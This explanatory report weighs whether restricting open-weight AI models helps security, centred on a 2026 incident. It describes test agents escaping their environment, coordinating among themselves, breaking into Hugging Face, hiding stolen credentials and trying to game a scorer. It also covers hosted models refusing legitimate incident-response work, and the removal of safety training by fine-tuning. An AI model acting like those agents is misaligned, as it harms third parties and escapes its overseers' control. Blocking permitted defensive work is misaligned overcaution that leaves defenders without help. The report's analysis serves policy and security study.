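# Would restricting open-weight AI models help or harm security? The evidence since a Chinese model helped investigate the Hugging Face attack

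## What publishing a model's weights changes for attackers and defenders

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The question of whether governments should restrict such models became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. American hosted models refused to analyse the evidence, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Some people concluded that restrictions would deprive defenders of tools they need. Others answered that attackers can download the same models, and that defenders would do better with vetted access, in which a developer gives users it has checked a version of a closed model that refuses fewer requests.

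### Weights and hosted access

A language model turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on many examples, and they determine how it behaves, according to a July 2024 report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Training is expensive, and the UK-led *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights has the product of that spending and can alter it for a tiny fraction of the cost.

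With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or an approved host controls. Users reach the model through a web page or an API (a channel that lets other software use the model), so every request passes through those machines. With an open-weight model, users can copy the weights and run them on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines, and by default the developer sees none of their requests. Some specialist companies also host open-weight models for paying customers. These companies know which models their customers use and could monitor that use, but a customer who dislikes a host's rules can run the same weights elsewhere.

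Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but this has limited security value because the weights are enough to run and repurpose it. Licence terms are also a weak restraint. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

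### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model can stack several defences, and publication affects each of them differently.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Because this training changes the weights, every copy of the model includes the refusals, but they can be removed, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can prompt the safety-trained model itself to write them. This concession carries some weight because the framework was written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company that makes GLM. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

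Attackers don't each have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one competent person can do it and post the result for everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

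Users can also bypass a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and customers have used developers' paid fine-tuning services to weaken safety training. But someone who jailbreaks a hosted model still has to get past the developer's other safeguards, and the developer can fix the weakness soon afterwards.

Filters, the next layer of protection, are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling such tools "trivial" for anyone with access to the model.

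Once a model runs on a user's own machine, its developer can't monitor how it is used. A company that hosts a model can log requests and look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one customer probing hundreds of networks. A developer that has published the weights can only guess at misuse from indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems or modified versions that turn up in public. The developer also can't check users' identities, and it can't ban them because they have no accounts to close.

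The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, largely agrees. It considers safeguards around the model, access control and later maintenance "largely infeasible" once weights are public, and safeguards inside the model much more difficult.

Removing dangerous material from the data before training may give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns the material and so has no hidden ability that fine-tuning on a few examples could restore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this method resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But the good results come mostly from biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined. They give the example of hacking, where finding a flaw in order to patch it takes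 largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. A user can also give the model the missing information while using it. Filtering, the most durable known safeguard, is therefore unproven against cyberattacks, the subject of most of this dispute.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it also released in 2025, because users keep the copies they download. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of that model a month.

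Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. The French company Mistral once published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could remove it. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model, but nobody has to install it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public, so waiting has value when the dangers are uncertain. Safety work therefore has to happen before release, and testers should examine what the model could do after a skilled team has modified its weights, rather than how it behaves as shipped. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and released the original weights after concluding that the modified version was not substantially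 more dangerous than models already available.

### What defenders gain from running a model themselves

Investigating a break-in with an AI model involves giving it the attacker's commands and malicious code. A hosting provider's filter can mistake this for preparation for an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the refusals the company encountered to guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". If the company runs a model on its own machines, no outside provider can block its requests in this way.

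Running a model locally also keeps the evidence private. Attack logs often contain working passwords and customer data, and a security team may be unwilling or legally unable to send them to an outside company during an emergency. Defenders can also adapt the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on their own systems or running it on a network with no internet connection.

Defenders also benefit because published weights cannot be recalled, so nobody can take the model away from them either. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any security team that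 relied on them lost access without warning.

Defenders who want these gains from the largest open-weight models need costly hardware and people who know how to run it. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a model and have it ready before an incident, so that a host's guardrails cannot lock them out and the attacker's data and any stolen credentials stay in house. Running a model locally avoids the host's filters but not the refusals trained into the weights. The model may still refuse to examine a piece of malware, in which case defenders can fine-tune it to remove the refusals, as attackers do.

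### Marginal risk

That an attacker could misuse an open-weight model proves little by itself, since attackers can also misuse search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools. What matters is the marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built the framework on which much of the later policy debate draws. They ask an analyst to

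1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. show what open models add to the risk;
5. judge how easily new defences could meet the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves. They found the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on a laptop or a phone, and victims had already been harmed. They found the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for the job and they knew of no evidence that anyone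 had used open models for it successfully.

That second finding dates from February 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since. It also rested on a stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. The refusals at Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that defenders would have that access in an emergency.

NTIA adopted the idea in its own report and made it stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open weights than for closed models, greater than for other technologies, and greater for future releases than for weights already in circulation. The last condition makes it hard to restrict a model on evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already out and tend to find proof of danger too late to withhold them.

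A serious objection to using marginal risk as the only measure is that each release may add an acceptably small risk compared with the one before while the total grows large, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discussed an earlier form of this problem, the argument that publishing dangerous research is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should set that argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for rules that bind every developer, but it is less useful to a single government whose rules stop at its own border.

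### The substitution test

A restriction helps security if it hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders. Each side loses the difference between what it could do with the restricted model and what it can do with the best alternative. The idea goes back to Shevlane and Dafoe, who were writing about scientific papers. They used the term "counterfactual possession" for whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway. They added that publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. For AI models, this suggests that a restriction would hinder moderately skilled attackers most, and would hinder a state agency with its own researchers much less.

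Whether a restriction helps security depends on how good a substitute attackers can find, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers using a new open-weight model attempt 100 intrusions a year that would succeed against unaided defenders. Defenders use the same model to stop 30 per cent of them, so 70 succeed. If a government prevents the release, defenders go back to older tools, which stop only 10 per cent. If attackers must also go back to older tools, they attempt 60 such intrusions and 54 succeed, so the restriction helps. If attackers find a nearly equal model elsewhere, they attempt 90 and 81 succeed, so the restriction does harm. The break-even point is about 78 attempts, since 90 per cent of 78 is roughly 70.

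Giving defenders a substitute changes the picture again. Suppose that vetted access to a closed model lets them stop 30 per cent as before:

| Successful intrusions a year (70 with no restriction; invented numbers) | Attackers fall back on older tools | Attackers find a nearly equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders fall back on older tools | 54 | 81 |
| Defenders get vetted access to a closed model | 42 | 63 |

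Restricting the model is worse than not restricting it in only one of the four cases, when attackers have a substitute and defenders don't. Much of the argument about open-weight models is about how close the real world is to that case.

For defenders, the main possible substitute for open weights is "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses this term for developers deliberately giving capable models to vetted security researchers and maintainers of widely used software before others get them. Whether this works depends partly on how many defenders pass the vetting and whether a small company can pass it during a weekend attack.

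If a model is restricted, attackers could turn to older open models, jailbroken closed ones, or copies of the restricted model itself. The AI reporter Tony Peng has argued that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy (2026) rejects this argument in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He replies that people need somewhere to find the weights and machines to run them on, and that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. His argument holds for casual attackers and for anyone who wants to run a very large model on rented American hardware. It is weak for groups that have their own machines or a host in a country that does not cooperate. MacCarthy himself says that the fix for offshore facilities is international cooperation, above all with China.

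In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If that pace holds and other developers keep publishing, withholding one model would delay attackers' access to a comparable one by months. How much that delay helps security depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

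### What "restriction" can mean

Restrictions on open-weight models can apply to developers before they publish the weights or to users afterward. Companies with lawyers are the most likely to obey restrictions on users, and many of those companies are defenders.

- Testing before release: a government body or outside auditor examines the model, ideally with its refusals removed, and may advise against publication or block it.
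- Staged release: the developer gives the model to selected partners first and publishes the weights later.
- Removing dangerous training data: the developer filters out hazardous material so that the model never learns it.
- Export licences: the developer needs the state's permission before people abroad may have the model.
- Procurement bans: public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, may not buy or use certain models.
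- Bans on use: the law forbids companies or individuals to run or host a model, even one already in circulation.
- Disclosure duties: the developer must document the model and tell users about its known risks, as the European Union's voluntary code of practice already encourages.

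## The attack on Hugging Face and what GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share datasets and AI models, including GLM-5.2. In July 2026, AI agents broke into it. These agents are models that carry out many steps by themselves with tools such as a command line. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In each task, an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack on a practice target.

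### The intrusion of 9 to 13 July

No model had solved 198 of those tasks, and some had no solution. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 said that agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up and often looked for ways to cheat. Agents had laid some of the groundwork for the attack during training. In May, they had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and in late June they took control of it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. The service broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

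From 8 July, agents escaped the test environment through another unknown flaw in the same service. They then broke into Hugging Face's production machines using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had left exposed online.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to the summary of its investigation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). For about two days of that period, the agents were mostly preparing on outside machines. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Saturday 11 July was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent of the total, according to the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026). OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours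 to go from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

### How the two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

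OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later its monitoring flagged strange activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

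More detail came out over the following five weeks. Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI added seven short points to its own statement the next day, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

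The attribution to OpenAI is about as firm as such findings get. OpenAI and Hugging Face, working from separate logs, found the same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account, even though OpenAI had every reason to want a different result. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI server. METR's team read about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, but its independence was limited. It spent six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or study Hugging Face's defence, and the evidence about that defence comes almost entirely from Hugging Face itself.

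### The models behind the attack

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, never meant to release and has not publicly named. The model is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released that month. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One agent running on it repeated an attack that the research model had developed, and ran code on another part of Hugging Face's production systems. Others read small numbers of rows from private datasets.

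Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around the versions it sells. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that tell its commercial coding agent to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with its commercial setup, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. Those experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Anyone running downloaded weights can also leave these safeguards out.

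No human directed the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR counted roughly 1,200 that found one another through an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers.

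### What they reached, and what they did not

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and gained administrator-level access to one cluster connected to it. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private repositories. These figures come from OpenAI's report.

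The attack did little damage to customers. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had affected their data. By 27 July it had found that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records the intruder read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets, or on the software packages it publishes. A malicious package could have spread the attack to many other companies.

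OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents altered code in a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered an automatic test run before the request was closed. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the company's review found no unauthorised changes. These accounts appear to conflict, unless the review describes what remained after the clean-up. In both accounts, no altered code reached a release.

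The attack also affected other companies in a minor way. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI said the models got into four accounts on four public services. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The models used the customer's badly secured application as a base but did not break into Modal's own platform.

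### Four stages of defence

According to Hugging Face's documents, the company's response involved several kinds of work, and AI had a different part in each. People who later argued about the response often treated it as a single act by a single model.

| Stage | What Hugging Face did | Part played by AI | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sorted security alerts and linked the ones that belonged together | A language model did the sorting | None |
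| Eviction | Closed the way in, cut network access, rebuilt compromised machines | None described in the disclosure | None |
| Log analysis | Reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events | Agents read the log and decoded disguised files | GLM-5.2, after hosted models blocked requests |
| Credential changes | Cancelled and replaced passwords, keys and access tokens | The log analysis showed which ones the intruder had touched | GLM-5.2, indirectly |

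Detection only partly worked. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security alerts from daily noise, and it credits this system with flagging the compromise. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the 27 July timeline, reports that the system misjudged how serious the alerts were and did not page the on-call staff. This fits one of the fixes Hugging Face listed on 16 July, which was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents had entered the production systems on a Saturday, and the last recorded action was on the Monday.

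The security team identified the part of the dataset-processing system through which the agents had entered, shut it down and cut access to the internal network. The last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, which noze places after the team cut access. The team then rebuilt the compromised machines.

It also replaced credentials well beyond those it knew the agents had stolen, including, according to ZenML, credentials for clusters the agents had not directly entered. Replacing everything is safer when a defender can't be sure what an intruder has copied, since one forgotten key can let the intruder back in. The broader replacement also made the outcome depend less on whether the log analysis had found every stolen credential.

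### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first gave the log to leading models through their developers' commercial services. It did not name the models on 16 July, but the later timeline identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. In the words Forlini quotes, they "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic must have restored some version of Fable by mid-July, after the shutdown that followed the US export order.

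The requests failed because they contained the intruder's real commands and malicious code. An attacker whose code had failed might send similar material and ask a similar question. It is hard to tell from a request's wording who sent it, and anyone can claim to be a defender. According to noze's summary of the timeline, the guardrails treated analysing an exploit as equivalent to launching one.

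At least for Fable 5, the obstacle was probably its filters rather than a lack of ability. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking skills, but has added filters for cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. Anthropic can adjust these filters and has since done so. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks served no protective purpose. The figure doesn't show whether a log full of live attack code would now get through.

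Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

### What GLM-5.2 did with the log

The company then set up GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used a version that the chipmaker Nvidia had compressed by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. NVIDIA (2026) had published this version on 25 June under a licence that permits commercial use, so Hugging Face could start without applying to anyone.

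The agents had encrypted, compressed and split up much of what they sent, which hid stolen passwords and keys from an ordinary text search. Such a search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually recovered. With GLM-5.2's help, the team worked out the scheme and found the decryption key, which the agents had left in the logs. The analysis also produced a timeline and a list of the credentials involved, and it separated real damage from decoy activity. GLM-5.2 then helped build a tool for browsing the results.

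Hugging Face says that no attacker data or credentials left its environment because GLM-5.2 ran locally. That can describe only the work done with GLM-5.2, because the requests that hosted models blocked had already gone to an outside provider. The company did not say in its disclosure whether any of those requests contained live credentials.

Hugging Face also says that it did "in hours what would usually take days". This is plausible, since reading 17,000 events by hand is slow, and speed matters while stolen keys may still work. But Hugging Face is comparing analysis with language models to analysis without them, so the claim doesn't show how GLM-5.2 compares with Claude, or with another open-weight model, on the same log. Hugging Face didn't give the number of hours or an error rate in the disclosure. Those hours must refer to the first reconstruction, because the detailed timeline came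 out two weeks after the attack ended.

METR's experience gives some reason to ask whether the AI analysis contained errors. Its researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable" even though they were using some of the best closed models available. Hugging Face could at least test part of its results directly, by checking whether decoded files were readable and comparing the agents' logged actions with its platform's own records.

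### Did a Chinese model stop the attack?

Several headlines said that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack or helped to stop it. On 22 July, the *South China Morning Post* published Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Zhipu is another name for Z.AI). On the technology site TechRadar, the page title of Udinmwen (2026), *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, says that GLM-5.2 "stops rogue OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol", although GPT-5.6 Sol played the lesser part in the attack. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in China's state-run *Global Times*, took the phrase about reining in the agent from a Reuters report, but its own text says that the model helped to analyse data.

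Hugging Face's documents do not support these headlines. Its disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only for the log analysis. The order of events also counts against the headlines. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says that it retrieved the agents' logs "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", from the outside machine the agents had used as a base, and that the reconstruction rests on those logs. The team was therefore already acting against the intruder when it obtained the main evidence that GLM-5.2 later decoded.

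The attack was also weakening by then. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, more than a day before the last recorded action, but could not establish why. The remaining agents were still doing harm on the 13th, so cutting their access mattered. But part of the decline happened on OpenAI's side, which neither Hugging Face's staff nor GLM-5.2 could influence.

Security teams use "containment" broadly, to include finding out which keys an intruder holds. In that broad sense, Shen's article is easier to defend than its headline, because its first sentence says only that GLM-5.2 "helped contain" the attack. The model probably did make the clean-up faster and more complete. But Hugging Face credits it with an investigation, while a reader of the headlines would picture one AI system fighting another in real time.

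Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), published on 20 July, makes a different mistake. It says that the company used the Chinese model "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Hugging Face did use the model to understand the scope, but on detection it said only that a language model sorted its alerts, and it did not say which one. By October, some coverage was clearer about the sequence. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 was used in a forensic review after the security team had contained the intrusion.

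### What Hugging Face has not said

The disclosure does not name the model that sorted the alerts. If it was a closed model behind a commercial service, American hosted AI helped catch the attack and failed only at the next stage. If it was an open-weight model, Hugging Face relied on open weights for more of its defence than it disclosed.

The refusals are also poorly documented. Forlini, ZenML and noze identify Opus and Fable without version numbers, and "a large part" is the only measure of how much the models declined. It isn't clear, for example, whether they refused to decode malicious code but agreed to sort events by time, or whether they would have accepted a request with the live code removed. Without the requests, outsiders can't test whether a more careful prompt or a slightly looser filter would have been enough.

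Hugging Face also did not say in its disclosure whether it had asked any developer for vetted access before it turned to GLM-5.2. OpenAI offered such access only after the attack. Hugging Face may have applied and been turned down, found that approval would take too long, or not thought of applying during the emergency.

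## What the Hugging Face case shows about restricting open models

Within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, opponents of restrictions on open-weight models were citing it as evidence. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Attackers ignore the rules that developers set for using their models.
2. Hosted closed models refuse to help defenders, because their filters cannot tell a defender from an attacker.
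3. At Hugging Face, an open-weight model did the work that hosted models had refused.
4. Restricting open-weight models would therefore harm defence.

### Who made the argument, and their interests

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made the most direct case for open models, saying that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" and that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack.

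Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the incident "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts. But he compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend mostly on the person using it, and would rather promote responsible use than try to make the model safe. He also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamper their open competitors. The hammer comparison leaves out that someone has to notice irresponsible use, and no host is watching when people run downloaded weights.

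David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI and crypto adviser to President Trump, was worried about competition and saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". His complaint about refusals in American models would apply even if nobody had proposed restricting open ones, but Ng quotes it in his defence of open weights.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, was more careful, saying that a safety regime puts defenders at a disadvantage if it restricts them "while capable models remain available for attackers".

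According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* (2026), Chinese state media increasingly present the country's open releases as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain". Beijing wants other countries to see China as an alternative to the United States. Z.AI also has to satisfy its investors, having raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July.

The other side has interests too, since companies that sell closed models would gain if governments restricted free competitors. But not all of them have publicly pushed for restrictions. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft in an open letter about open source. The article also asked whether the companies meant it.

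Hugging Face drew a much narrower conclusion in its disclosure than its chief executive did. The company did not object to safety measures on hosted models, and it made no recommendation about regulating open releases.

### Do usage rules restrain attackers?

The attackers in this case were OpenAI's own agents, running without their usual filters. The incident therefore doesn't show how criminals get around the rules on commercial models or what they do with open ones.

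This also weakens Ng's version of the argument. He contrasts the open model that helped with closed models, which their makers call safe because of their guardrails. But OpenAI had switched the guardrails off, so the attack doesn't show that they fail.

Safeguards can hinder attackers even though attackers ignore rules. AsiaOne reports that in recent AI-enabled breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting their work as legitimate defence. They would not have needed this trick if the models had answered everyone. The deception also explains why developers are reluctant to trust users who say their work is defensive. An attacker running an open-weight model with weak refusals doesn't need to deceive it, so the effectiveness of closed models' refusals depends partly on how capable open models are.

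### How closed models treat security requests

Hosted models refuse defenders' requests only for some kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cybersecurity work. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said in June that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its other models, so Fable 5's filters stop more borderline requests.

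Pressure from the US government also gives developers good reason to refuse too many requests. According to Forlini, the government issued the June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable's hacking safeguards. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own hacking safeguards.

Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* says that any user may ask for a code review, look for flaws in their own source code or sort security alerts, but that filters may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Reading an intruder's live commands and code, as Hugging Face wanted to do, is close to malware analysis. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says more bluntly that the safeguards on the company's public models "block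 most cyber work".

They also block requests with no obvious connection to an attack. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude's coding agent to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. The agent returned a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

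A model that refuses a request can still offer useful help. OpenAI published a comparison of how GPT-5.5 responded to vetted and ordinary users who asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in web software. The model built the exploit for the vetted user. For the ordinary user, it either flagged the conversation or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for searching logs.

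Developers can also change what their filters block. Anthropic expected the filters on Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, to intervene 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. They allow users to look for flaws in source code but restrict writing exploits and scanning compiled programs. MINT Research (2026) cautions that the figure measures how often the filters intervene, not how many harmless requests they still block or how many harmful ones they miss.

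### Which property of GLM-5.2 did the work?

The analysis went ahead mainly because GLM-5.2's refusals are weak. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention fine-tuning the model to remove refusals, which might have been necessary with a stricter model.

Running GLM-5.2 locally mattered for confidentiality, not for the quality of the analysis. The model could probably have analysed the log just as well on a cloud company's servers, if the company had added no extra filters. Open weights made it possible to run the model locally, which a closed model would not have allowed even if it had refused fewer requests.

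The model's Chinese origin did not directly help the investigation. Hugging Face chose it "not for a lack of trying American ones" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), and the copy it ran had come through an American company, Nvidia. Origin mattered only because the best open-weight models were Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so a defender looking for the strongest one in July would have ended up with a Chinese model.

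### Would another model have served?

An American open-weight model might have been enough for the investigation. OpenAI's gpt-oss was nearly a year old by then, and Hugging Face has not published any comparison of models on its log. But GLM-5.2 was also well behind the models that carried out the attack. CAISI rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. It could still decode what the stronger models had hidden, partly because they had left the decryption key in the logs. Reconstructing an attack seems to take less skill than carrying one out, so a model weaker than GLM-5.2 might have done at least part of the job. However, GLM-5.2 can take in a lot of text at once. A model that takes in less would have needed the 17,000 events in smaller pieces, and might have missed more of the connections between them.

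Most restrictions on new releases would leave older open-weight models in circulation, so defenders would lose only the newest open model's advantage over the last one released before the restriction. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. If China had held it back for six weeks of testing, Hugging Face would have had to use a predecessor, perhaps with somewhat worse results. A US law against running Chinese models would have hurt the company more, because it would have ruled out the predecessors too.

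With vetted access, Hugging Face could probably have used a closed model to analyse the log. OpenAI and Anthropic both had vetting programmes before July, and OpenAI's now lists incident response and malware analysis among its approved uses. But Hugging Face would have had to send live credentials to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would not have known that OpenAI's own agents had stolen those credentials.

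### Loosening refusals is a different policy from leaving open releases alone

The incident is direct evidence that American closed models refused too much incident-response work in July 2026. Developers could fix that with more precise filters or vetted access, whatever governments decide about open weights. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told reporters he favored keeping safeguards but replacing a "one-size-fits-all refusal layer" with access that depends on who the user is.

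Some of the evidence offered for open models has the same limitation. The Next Web cites an open letter in which 100 cybersecurity experts argued that a US restriction on a frontier model hurt defenders more than attackers. The restriction was probably the June order against Anthropic, whose models are closed. If so, the experts were objecting to losing a closed model, and their letter supports wider access to closed models at least as much as it supports publishing weights.

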